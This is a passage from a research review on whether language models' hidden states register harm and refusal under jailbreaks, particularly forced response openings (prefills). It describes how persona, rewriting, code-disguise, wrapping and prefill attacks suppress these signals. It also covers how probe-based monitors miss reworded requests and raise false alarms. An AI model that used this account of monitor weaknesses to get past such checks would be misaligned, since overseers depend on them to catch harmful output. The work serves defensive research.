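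Kwon's probe uses the last token before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found states grouped by refusal. Two of Kwon's results suggest that the probe nonetheless detects more than refusal. First, SmolLM2 accepted 37% of the harmful requests even without a prefill. With the prefill it complied with all of them, and the mean harm score was 0.958. Since scores cannot exceed 1, the requests it had accepted without a prefill must have averaged at least 0.89, assuming that both figures come from the same requests. Second, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of the benign requests that merely sound harmful, but their mean harm score was only 0.23. These findings need not contradict the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found, because a probe can pick up a small component of the state that has little effect on which cluster is nearest.

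### Whether the probes detect harm

The benign requests in that last result come from a test Kwon designed to separate harm from alarming vocabulary. Before looking at any outcome, Kwon fixed a list of trigger words in eight categories, including weapons, drugs and fraud. Kwon divided the harmful requests, all from AdvBench, by whether they contained a trigger word. The benign requests were Alpaca instructions and the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

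| 120 requests in each group | Refused by Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without | 100% | 0.982 |
| Benign, sounds harmful | 59% | 0.225 |
| Benign, ordinary | 8% | 0.035 |

The trigger words on the list evidently made no difference to the scores of harmful requests. But all of these requests come from the collection on which Kwon trained the probe, and they share its phrasing whether or not they contain a trigger word. The scores could therefore still depend on that phrasing.

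Phrasing matters, as the probe's mean score of 0.49 on the differently worded unsafe prompts in XSTest suggested. The safe prompts in XSTest average 0.21, and the AUC between the two sets is 0.79, well above chance but far below 0.996. Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, which raised the mean score to 0.89 for unsafe prompts and 0.61 for safe ones. The probe separated the two sets no better than before, and the AUC barely changed, at 0.78.

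Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such probes mostly learn phrasing and trigger words. Their probes, trained on the last-layer state at the last token, were over 98% accurate on requests from the training collections. They could fail almost completely on unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on two other collections correctly classified between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench's requests as harmful. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

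In their most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labeled only 8 to 37% of these versions as harmless. Accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100% when GPT-4o also rephrased them, which indicates that the original sentence pattern had been enough to trigger the probes.

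A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests well even in a model that has learned nothing. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. At 39 points in training, they computed a direction from the model's average states over harmful and harmless requests and measured how well it separated new ones. The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher near the start. Different words produce different vectors even in a random network, so a direction can separate two sets of requests that use different words.

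When Maruyama and Pace had the test requests reworded, the early AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. The random network dropped to about chance only on the bomb-and-bread kind of pairs from Wang and colleagues, where the AUC also rose broadly with training. So the trained model's states contain information about harm that the random network's states lack, but an AUC of 0.996 between AdvBench and Alpaca can't show this.

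Two other papers report mixed evidence on how much probes add beyond keywords. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-frequency classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks but much worse on tests without the keywords they learned. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly outperformed word-based baselines on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set.

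The hidden states may still contain a harmfulness signal despite these failures. If phrasing is enough to separate the training examples, a probe can learn phrasing even when a better signal is available. The failures do limit what Kwon's scores can establish, which is mainly that the model represents the requests in question similarly to typical harmful requests. The steering experiments and the matched pairs are stronger evidence that models represent the harm in a request.

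### Attacks that rewrite the request

Many jailbreaks change the request itself, and the invariance does not protect against them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness at the last request token and refusal at the last header token for three types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The last row of the table follows from the architecture.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
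|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | stays high | suppressed |
| Rewriting the request in other terms | suppressed | stays active |
| Disguising the request as code | suppressed | suppressed |
| Prefill | unchanged | unchanged |

The second row is puzzling because the refusal signal was active before the answer began, yet the model complied. The row's low harmfulness reading may also partly reflect phrasing, since Chua and colleagues computed their direction from AdvBench requests and rewrites are meant to sound different from the original requests.

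*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by testing probes on the same harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak text. Across three models, probes on the final prompt token detected about 95% of the plain requests but 64% to 87% of the wrapped ones. The same probes detected over 99% of AdvBench requests, so the near-total failures that Wang and colleagues found on unfamiliar collections are not inevitable.

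In many of the missed cases, Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapped prompt, and in those cases the probe always detected harm at the request's own tokens. This is partly because tokens attend only backward, so wrapping text after the request cannot change the states at the request, and neither can a prefill. That wrapping text does affect the state at the end of the prompt, and text placed before the request can change both. Taking the highest score at any token flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt, so it does not solve the problem.

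### Monitoring the request

A monitor that uses the request's hidden states gives the same score with or without a prefill. Kwon's probe flagged all of the AdvBench requests that the models had been made to answer and none of the Alpaca instructions. Kwon points out that this result is just the probe's ordinary accuracy on requests without a prefill. A prefill likewise doesn't affect a separate classifier that reads only the text of the request, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

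Probes for this signal also raise false alarms on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Kwon's probe flagged 12% of the safe XSTest prompts, and the version trained on mixed data flagged 64%. Other probes flagged 23 to 36% in Doda's three models, 29 to 42% on the independent set in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, and 40 to 80% in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

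Even the lowest of these false-positive rates makes most flags wrong when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful and that the monitor catches all 10. At a false-positive rate of 12%, it also flags about 119 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in thirteen is correct. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms would miss more harmful requests, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another in the study of base and distilled models. Doda got better results by scoring the whole sequence of states across the user's text, which caught 97 to 98% of the wrapped requests and falsely flagged 6 to 15% of the safe XSTest prompts.

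A prefill can't change the score of a monitor that reads the harm signal stored for the request. This protects the monitor, but it also means that if the request is innocuous and the harm enters only with the prefill, the score stays low however harmful the answer becomes. The monitor also helps only where someone runs it, and a person with a copy of the weights can prefill the answer without running the monitor.

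## How harm and refusal signals change through the forced opening

A prefill can first affect the hidden states at the forced tokens. Researchers can track the harmfulness and refusal signals through these tokens one at a time, until the model starts writing. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked a safety probe's output through entire responses, but for jailbreaks that change the request, which can alter the signals before the response begins.

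Yang and colleagues took the most detailed measurements under a prefill, using a recent method for translating hidden states into words. The meaning of their numbers depends on how that method works.

### The Jacobian lens

A model converts its final-layer state into logits by multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Earlier states are harder to translate into words because the remaining layers have yet to transform them. The logit lens, an older method, ignores those layers and applies $W_U$ directly. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output, and the results are unreliable in early layers.

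The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what the remaining layers do. A small change to the state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ alters the final-layer state at $t$ and at every later token $t'$. The matrix of derivatives that describes this effect is the Jacobian. It varies with the text and the position, so the method averages it over many texts and positions to get one matrix per layer:

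$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before $W_U$, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

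The average also covers effects on later tokens, so the result isn't a prediction of the next token. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as content the model could go on to put into words. If "illegal" ranks high for a state, similar states tend to make the model more likely to write "illegal" at that point or later.

The lens largely shows what the next few words are likely to be. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each position affects the final-layer states at that position and later ones. A small share of the pairs of positions accounted for most of the influence. Many of these pairs linked a token to its own final-layer state or a nearby one, particularly in later layers, and the others involved a few special positions linked to much of the text. In the middle of a stock phrase, the next few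 words are the rest of the phrase, so a refusal score could fall there even if the model still represented the request in the same way.

Yan and colleagues also found that the lens is less accurate in early layers, because a single averaged matrix poorly approximates many layers of nonlinear computation. This matters less for a reading taken past the middle of the network.

### From word lists to scores

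The lens gives each word $w$ a direction at each layer. Without the rescaling, the score for $w$ is $\langle J_\ell^{\top} u_w,\, h\rangle$, where $u_w$ is the word's row in $W_U$. A state $h$ that lies further along $J_\ell^{\top} u_w$ gives the word a higher score, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains. Yang and colleagues used these directions to define a refusal score and a harmfulness score.

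1. They wrote two word lists. The refusal list has words such as "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "decline", and the harmfulness list has words such as "illegal", "unethical", "dangerous" and "malicious". Both include some Chinese, and the second also has some Russian.
2. For each listed word that the model stores as a single token, they took the row of $W_U$, subtracted the average row of the whole vocabulary and multiplied the result by $J_\ell^{\top}$.
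3. Similar words give overlapping directions, so they used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that the words in each list have most in common. They kept only the leading one for harmfulness. For refusal, they kept as many as it took to cover 90% of the total squared size.
4. At each token, they took the cosine with the direction and converted it to the standardised score $z_t$, for which 0 is the benign mean. The benign text was 500 requests with ordinary answers.

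The header and the response each have their own benign mean and standard deviation.

The quality of these directions depends on the word lists. Unlike Kwon's harm probe, they don't come from a collection of harmful requests, so they can't have picked up the phrasing of AdvBench. According to Barez and colleagues, a limitation of the lens is that it works mainly with single tokens, which excludes most phrases.

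The kind of harm word on the list also matters. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, applied the lens at four points in each response while small Qwen models were refusing. They took the 20 highest-ranked words at each point and separated those naming harmful goals or methods from those expressing recognition of a hazard. In one refusal the lens showed "phishing", which names a method of deception. The harmfulness list used for the prefill measurements has general labels for wrongdoing but no such topic words. Its score therefore reflects a model's readiness to call something harmful more than the amount of harmful content in its state, so a model could score low while preparing a detailed harmful answer.

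### Scores in 572 prefilled runs

Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 572 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each with the same short, agreeable prefill. The model produced the harmful content in 383 cases (successes for the attacker) and did not in the other 189. The table gives the average scores at layer 19 of 32. The next two layers showed the same pattern.

| | First forced token | Last forced token | Average over the model's own text |
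|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, successes | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, failures | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, successes | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, failures | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the successes, the refusal score fell by 54% over the opening and the harmfulness score fell by 16%. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "refusal-state erosion" and base J-Anchor, their method for restoring refusal, on it. In the failures, the refusal score fell by only 23%, and the harmfulness score stayed level and then rose.

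At the end of the prefill, the refusal signal at layer 19 was still 0.72 standard deviations above the benign baseline, although according to the paper's summary it had reached the baseline by then. It came near zero only when averaged over the text that the model wrote itself. More than a third of the total fall, 0.49 out of 1.34, came after the forced text had ended. So the model still had some refusal signal when it produced its first free token, but too little to make it refuse.

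The forced words are the same in all 572 runs, so they can't explain the difference in signals between successes and failures at those tokens. For refusal, the gap was 0.59 at the first forced token, which is most of the 0.94 it reached by the last. Some requests evidently produced a stronger refusal signal than others before the opening, and the opening then widened the difference.

Harmfulness at the header shows no such protective effect. It averaged 3.80 for the successes and 3.38 for the failures, so the prefill worked more often on requests with higher harmfulness scores. The difference is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may instead reflect the mix of requests, since the attack succeeded on about 65% of requests from two of the benchmarks and 54% from the third. Still, the result counts against the idea that a stronger harmfulness signal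 at the header makes a model more resistant to prefills. In Kwon's experiment with a weaker prefill, higher harm scores did go with refusal, but that result came from only 70 requests.

The division into successes and failures is somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues elsewhere report success rates on the same 572 requests that correspond to 355 successes according to one automatic judge and 394 according to another. A failure may also be an evasive or useless answer instead of a refusal.

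The scores for the model's own text are weaker evidence than those at the forced tokens. Many failures contain an apology or a remark that the request is illegal, and the directions come from words like these. A state just before the model writes "cannot" will therefore score high on refusal almost by construction. This makes the gap between 1.58 and 0.23 partly another measure of how the responses turned out.

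### The drop at the first forced token

The harmfulness signal changes most before the part of the trajectory shown in the table. In the successes, it fell from 3.80 at the header to 1.55 at the first forced token, which is 90% of the total fall between the header and the end of the opening. Taken at face value, a single token removed more than half of the signal.

But the calibration also changes at this boundary. A state's score is the distance of its cosine above the benign mean, divided by the benign standard deviation, so the same distance gives a lower score where benign text varies more. The cosine may well vary more in responses than at the header, because the header token is the same in every conversation while benign answers contain varied words. If the standard deviation were 2.45 times as large in responses, a score of 3.80 at the header would fall to 1.55 with no change in distance.

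But a change of scale can't be the full explanation, because it would also have turned the failures' header score of 3.38 into 1.38, and they scored 1.56. The specific word at the first forced position may have its own effect on the score, and some of the harmfulness signal may really have faded. The published averages aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

This affects the claim that refusal weakens faster than harmfulness. It holds from the first forced token onward. Measured from the header, refusal in the failures fell by 1.89 and harmfulness by 1.81, which is hardly a difference. In the successes, harmfulness fell by 2.50 from the header but by only 0.25 within the opening. (The two scores also have different units, since each uses its own benign standard deviation.)

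The AUC between harmful and benign cases at each position would avoid the problem of scale, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on $\sigma$.

### What a score of 1.15 means for a single case

Yang and colleagues say harmfulness remains detectable in the successful runs. The average score of 1.15 over 383 runs is certainly different from zero, but this doesn't mean one could recognise an individual harmful response from its score.

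A rough estimate is possible if the scores follow normal distributions. Let benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the calibration intends, and let harmful ones have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below gives the share of harmful cases above a threshold that 5% of benign cases exceed.

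| Harmfulness in successes | Mean and standard deviation | Estimated AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 3.80 ± 0.95 | 0.997 | 99% |
| First forced token | 1.55 ± 0.52 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Last forced token | 1.30 ± 0.62 | 0.87 | 29% |
| Model's own text | 1.15 ± 1.02 | 0.79 | 31% |

Under these assumptions, the score separates harmful from benign cases almost perfectly at the header. In the model's own text, it misses about two thirds of harmful cases at a tolerable false-alarm rate, and about 13% of harmful responses score below the average benign one.

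The AUC estimate for the model's own text may be slightly too low. Each harmful value is an average over many tokens, and if the benign standard deviation describes single tokens, averages over benign responses would vary less than the formula assumes. Even if those averages didn't vary at all, the AUC would be only 0.87. However, the calibration used ordinary benign requests, and harmless requests about alarming subjects would probably score higher and be harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

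By the same calculation, harmfulness at the last forced token separates successes from failures with an AUC of about 0.62, so it only weakly predicts whether the model will comply. All of these figures are for a single direction at one layer, and a probe that uses the whole state could do better.

### Harmless openings lower the reading too

Kwon tracked a similar quantity, the projection of the state at the start of the response onto the harm probe's direction, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The projection was 2.80 for harmful requests without a prefill, which the model went on to refuse, and 0.22 with a short, agreeable prefill. The drop looks like the collapse of the harmfulness signal, and Kwon checked this interpretation by prefilling harmless openings for the same harmful requests.

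| Opening of the response to a harmful request | Projection |
|---|---|
| None forced; the model refuses | 2.80 |
| Agrees to the request | 0.22 |
| Agrees, but to write a poem | −0.11 |
| Introduces a fun fact | −0.82 |

Both harmless openings lowered the projection more than the attack did. The model also seldom refused after them (0 to 7% of cases), and it never wrote harmful instructions after the poem opening. A low projection therefore doesn't show that an attack has suppressed the harmfulness signal. Kwon concludes that the value reflects the content at the measured position and treats the drop from 2.80 to 0.22 only as an illustration.

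Even the starting value is confounded by wording. Without a prefill, the response begins with a refusal, so it differs from the prefilled response in its words as well as in anything else the prefill changes.

The order of the three forced openings has at least two possible explanations. Different words may have different projections for reasons unrelated to the request. Or the agreeable opening may score highest because it refers to the harmful answer, while the other two change the subject. In that case the projection measures the harm in the text at that position, and a low value wouldn't mean that the model no longer represented the request.

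Yang and colleagues' calibration removes the average difference between headers and responses, which Kwon's raw projection leaves in, but it doesn't remove the effect of particular words. Its zero point is an average over ordinary answers with varied wording, while the forced positions have the same few words in every run. Part of the successes' fall in harmfulness, from 1.55 to 1.30, or in refusal, from 1.57 to 0.72, may therefore come from the difference between the first forced word and the last. The failures had the same words, but their harmfulness score did not fall, so the words alone can't have lowered it in the successes unless they act differently on different requests. The refusal score fell by 0.50 in the failures and 0.85 in the successes, and the words could account for all of the first fall and a similar amount of the second.

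To separate the two effects, one would put the same opening after harmful and benign requests and take the difference at each token. If $\bar c_t(r, o)$ is the average cosine at token $t$ for requests of type $r$ with opening $o$, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_t(o) = \bar c_t(\text{harmful}, o) - \bar c_t(\text{benign}, o).$$

Both terms have the same words in the same positions, so whatever those words add regardless of the request cancels out. This leaves the effect of the request on the state at that token. The requests should come in pairs that differ only in the harmful part, like the bomb and bread requests of Wang and colleagues, so that their shared phrasing cancels too.

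Running this test with an agreeable opening and with a neutral one of the same length would distinguish three cases. If $\Delta_t$ stays level through the agreeable opening, the fall in the published scores came from the words in the opening. If it falls equally through both openings, the signal weakens with distance from the request, regardless of the text in between. Only a steeper fall through the agreeable opening would show that agreeing to the request weakens the signal.

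Yang and colleagues already have most of what this requires. They would still need to recalibrate on benign requests followed by the forced opening instead of ordinary answers.

### Tracking refusal from the output probabilities

Refusal can also be tracked without hidden states. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, introduce Temporal Logit Observability, which compares the logits of compliance words with those of refusal words at every step. Their margin is

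$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t),$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean of the ten highest logits among the tokens on one of two lists. The compliance list has expressions such as "certainly" and "step 1", and the refusal list has expressions such as "I cannot" and "sorry". A positive margin means that compliance words are ahead. Since a model computes logits at forced tokens too, one could follow the margin through a prefill, although Park and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that work through the user's side of the conversation.

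The experiment covered three attacks on four models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. The average margin over the first five response tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the margin before the first token. The step at which refusal words first moved ahead gave an AUC of 0.78. Much of the information about whether an attack succeeds therefore appears within the first few response tokens.

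These AUCs combine conditions with success rates from 5% to 80%, so a measure can score well partly by distinguishing between models and attacks. Within single conditions, the average AUC was 0.72 for the five-token margin and 0.68 for the crossing step. A plain search for refusal phrases averaged 0.70. For one attack on Qwen2.5-7B, all the margin measures were close to chance.

Park and colleagues also compared the margin with a refusal direction in the hidden states. They cite work by Yin and colleagues in which hidden-state refusal scores changed from token to token, a pattern known from reasoning models. In 10 of the 12 conditions, a margin more favourable to compliance went with a lower refusal reading. The correlation was at least 0.70 in magnitude for all three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the 572 prefilled runs. It was weaker for Mistral and Gemma, and for Qwen it had the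 opposite sign from the one expected under two of the three attacks. Park and colleagues attribute this to their fixed list of English words. The Llama results are some evidence that word-based scores track refusal in that model, but a prefill might change the relationship.

The margin can't replace the harmfulness score because its refusal list includes "illegal", "harmful", "dangerous" and "inappropriate", all of which Yang and colleagues count as harmfulness words. Prosvirnin and colleagues likewise put refusal, risk and illegality in one category. The overlap makes sense, since refusals often explain that a request is illegal or dangerous, but it means the harmfulness score in the prefilled runs may contain part of the refusal signal. The harmfulness score can't consist only of that signal, because the two scores diverged in the successes.

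Park and colleagues' calibration comes close to the matched comparison that the prefill measurements lack. They put benign requests into the same attack format and compared the harmful ones with them. With one story-like template on Mistral, the margin before the first response token was 3.04 for harmful requests and 3.10 for benign ones. A stopping rule based on the margin stopped none of the plain benign requests but 46% of the benign requests in an attack format.

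On Llama, changes in the margin tended to come one step before changes in the hidden-state refusal reading. Park and colleagues attribute this lag to the order of text generation, in which the logits at one step determine the next token and the hidden state at that token then reflects the word just written. If so, a refusal reading partly follows the words in the response, as Kwon's projection does. In ordinary generation those words come from the model's own probabilities, so their effect on the hidden state is hard to separate from the model's next-token preferences. A prefill supplies the words instead, so measuring the margin and the refusal reading together through it would show how closely the hidden state follows the supplied words when the model's probabilities favor other words.

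## Whether the model registers the harm in the text it is continuing

A probe that detects harm at a response token may be responding to the harmfulness of the user's request or of the answer in progress. If the model is only carrying forward a signal about the request, it has not assessed the text it is continuing.

### Harm in the request and harm in the response

Harmful requests and harmful responses usually occur together, but either can occur alone. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of judging harmful output, treats a response that only refuses or warns as harmless, however harmful the request was. A harmful request is also followed by harmless text when someone forces the response to begin as a poem, as Kwon did. The reverse happens when a user asks an ordinary cooking question and the prefill starts to explain how to make a poison.

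| | Harmless response text | Harmful response text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | a refusal, or a forced poem | a successful attack |
| Harmless request | an ordinary answer | a harmful prefill after a cooking question |

Suppose a probe's score at a response token is roughly

$$s = a\,q + b\,r,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the request is harmful, $r$ is 1 if the response text is harmful, and both are otherwise 0. A dataset that contains only successful attacks and ordinary answers reveals the sum $a+b$, because $q$ and $r$ always have the same value. The probe could separate such data perfectly with $b=0$, that is, without any information about the response. Measuring $a$ and $b$ separately requires one of the mixed cases.

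### Probes on generated tokens and on an inserted header

Zhang and colleagues compared two places to look for harm in the middle of a response. One was the last token of the response so far. For the other, they inserted a new assistant header at that point, as if the model's turn were starting again, and took the hidden state at one of the header's tokens. (They also use the inserted header as a defence.)

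They collected about 22,000 benign conversations from two public datasets and 11,000 harmful answers from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. They cut each response to 500 tokens and recorded both kinds of state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. They then trained a logistic regression to classify each state as harmful or benign.

Probes on the inserted header were over 99.5% accurate on the validation examples in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Always answering "benign" would have been about 67% accurate. Probes on the last generated token were less accurate at every layer.

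The gap also appeared to widen further into the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for harmful and benign cases overlapped at the start of the response, both at the inserted header and at the generated tokens. Later in the response, they moved apart at the header but became harder to separate at the generated tokens. The request stays the same throughout, so the growing separation at the header must come from the response text. The evidence for the trend at the generated tokens is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots of one layer. Such plots discard most of a hidden state, so a probe on the full state could still detect harm that the plots don't show.

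A probe could also separate the cases by writing style, since one fine-tuned GPT model wrote all the harmful answers and the benign ones came from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect detection under long prefills, but this doesn't rule out style because the same GPT model wrote the prefills. Their tests with rewritten requests are more informative because the tested models wrote those harmful answers themselves. Checks with the same probe reduced attack success on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%, and the probe flagged only 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. It had therefore learned more than the GPT model's style, although the attacks and the safe prompts still differed in the harmfulness of the request.

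Zhang and colleagues also varied what they inserted. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token that names the assistant's role often gave the clearest separation, sometimes clearer than the last token of the full header did. Other special tokens from the header also worked well, even alone. All of them worked far better than a newline.

Using a constant token can't fully explain the header's advantage, because an inserted newline is also the same in every sample. A constant token could still help, since the state at a generated token also has to represent the word there, which varies between samples and could obscure a harmfulness signal.

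### Hidden verdict or fresh assessment

Zhang and colleagues describe the inserted header as unlocking an assessment that the model has already made. They also say that the header prompts the model to rethink, and that its tokens gather evidence from the preceding text. These descriptions imply different answers about whether the model registers the harm while it is writing.

According to the hidden-verdict account, the states at the generated tokens already contain a conclusion that the text is harmful, and the header only makes it easy to read. According to the fresh-assessment account, the model first computes that conclusion at the header's tokens, by attending to the request and the response.

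On both accounts, the relevant information was available earlier. The inserted tokens are identical in every conversation, so whatever distinguishes a harmful case at the header must come from earlier states. But the written text also contains that information. The accounts differ on how much of the judging the model has done before it reaches the header.

The probe results favour a fresh assessment, at least over a complete verdict at the last generated token, because a probe should have found such a verdict more easily. The newline result also supports a fresh assessment. An inserted newline can attend to the same earlier states as an inserted header token, so if those states contained a finished verdict, one might expect the newline to pick it up nearly as well. Safety training has taught the model to decide at the header whether to refuse, and inserting a header may trigger that computation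 again. The newline result isn't conclusive, since a newline might not attend to a verdict that is there.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked seven internal features linked to refusal while Gemma 2 processed a harmful response. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and rose sharply at the inserted header. Zhang and colleagues analysed only one example, and they applied a tool built for the base model to the chat model. Their result also concerns the refusal signal, which can be absent when the harmfulness signal is present.

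An intermediate possibility is that the model registers harm locally, at the tokens where harmful phrases occur, without combining these signals into a judgement of the whole response. The model would then add up these partial results at the header. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the token scores for a prompt about employment scams were highest at manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords, which is consistent with local registration. However, that text was a prompt, not a response the model was continuing, and a probe can respond to keywords alone.

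Research on models' weights makes it more plausible that a model can write harmful text without assessing the harm in it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, sharply reduced harmful output under prefills and other attacks. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Generating harmful answers, refusing requests, explaining harm and detecting it depended on largely different weights.

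Even with separate weights for recognizing harm and producing harmful answers, both sets could be active while the model writes, with recognition having too little influence on the next word. This reading fits the finding that, after the pruning, models went back to refusing even when their answer began with a harmful prefill. The models evidently still had the ability to refuse under the prefill, and weakening the weights for harmful answers was enough to restore refusal. However, Orgad and colleagues tested what the models could do when asked, and did not measure whether they registered harm during the continuation.

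An attention knockout could help decide between the accounts. The experiment would insert the header but let it attend only to the last few generated tokens. If the header's state still separated harmful from benign responses, those tokens must already have encoded most of the distinction. If the separation disappeared and returned only when the header could attend to the full response, the header would be combining information from across the text. Blocking attention to the request alone would show how much the separation depends on what the user asked. Each version needs the usual control for the effect of removing attention itself.

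A simpler test would be to train a probe on all the generated tokens together, using the same conversations. If the probe matched the header's 99.5%, the evidence must have been easy to read before the insertion, though perhaps spread over many positions.

### The likelihood of a disclaimer

Models sometimes add a warning after writing something harmful. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, turned this habit into a measurement called SafeProbing, which needs no access to hidden states. At some point in the response, the method appends the words "Note that this is" and calculates how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the tokens of that ending are $d_1 \ldots d_m$, the score is the average loss

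$$L_t = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P\big(d_i \mid x,\, y_1 \ldots y_t,\, \text{“Note that this is”},\, d_1 \ldots d_{i-1}\big).$$

A low loss means that the model assigns the disclaimer a high probability as a continuation. The usual threshold is 2.0, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.14 per token. When the loss falls below this threshold, the method stops the response and returns a fixed refusal.

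The timing of the check matters a lot. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that ended without a harmful answer under three automated methods of rewriting or disguising requests. Checks during writing took place at randomly chosen steps.

| Model and attack | No check | Check at the end | Checks at 5% of steps | Checks at 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7 | 28.8 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
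| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 20.4 | 33.1 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DRA | 5.6 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ReNeLLM | 0.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DRA | 15.6 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Repeated checks are more likely to stop a response than a single check at the end, because one low value is enough. Benign responses go through the same checks, but in the original Qwen model the lowest loss during writing still separated harmful from benign responses much better than the loss at the end.

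In a response about identity theft, the loss on the appended phrase was 4.37 after a general introduction, 0.16 after a passage on obtaining personal details, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from such crimes. Harmful answers often end innocuously, and the word "this" in the appended phrase naturally refers to the latest passage, so a check at the end can miss earlier harm. A high loss there therefore doesn't mean that the model no longer registers that harm.

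These swings are good evidence that the score depends on the response text, because the request stayed the same throughout and a signal carried forward from it could not produce them. The score appears to reflect the last few sentences, with no sign of a lasting assessment of the whole answer.

The loss depends heavily on the wording of the phrase. For one attack on Qwen, the lowest loss during a response averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". At a threshold of 2.0, the second phrase would have flagged almost none of the same responses. A low loss therefore partly reflects how common the phrase is, and is informative only when compared with the loss for the same phrase on benign text.

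Zhao, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of each model to give the disclaimer more probability after harmful text and less after harmless text. Their training set included 100 refusals labelled as harmless, which should help the copy judge the response separately from the request. The original model still writes the answer, and the copy only checks it. The results after fine-tuning therefore show how well the copy detects harm, but give little evidence of what the original model registers.

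Fine-tuning the checker made a moderate difference. Averaged over the three attacks in the table, 17.6% of requests to Qwen ended safely without any check, 90.3% with the original model as its own checker, and 93.1% with the fine-tuned copy. For Mistral, the figures were 10.5%, 87.4% and 97.8%. Fine-tuning also reduced false alarms on the 250 safe XSTest prompts, from 23 to 18 for Qwen and from 17 to 11 for Mistral. Without fine-tuning, Qwen could match the copy's 93.1% with a threshold of 2.5, but then it refused 38 of the safe prompts.

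The original models, including Mistral, which has had little safety training, could already distinguish most of the harmful responses from benign ones. Results were less consistent on a smaller set of requests to other models. Without fine-tuning, only 48% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 50% to Qwen3-8B ended safely under the DRA attack, compared with 89% to 99% under three other attacks.

The attacks in these tests rewrote or disguised the request, and the model then wrote the whole answer itself. SafeProbing might work as well after a prefill, which usually leaves the harmful request in plain view, but these results don't establish that. The measurement also can't distinguish a judgment the model had already made but not expressed from one it made only in response to the appended words. Like the inserted header, those words can prompt the model to assess text it would otherwise have continued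 without assessing.

### Pooling over many tokens

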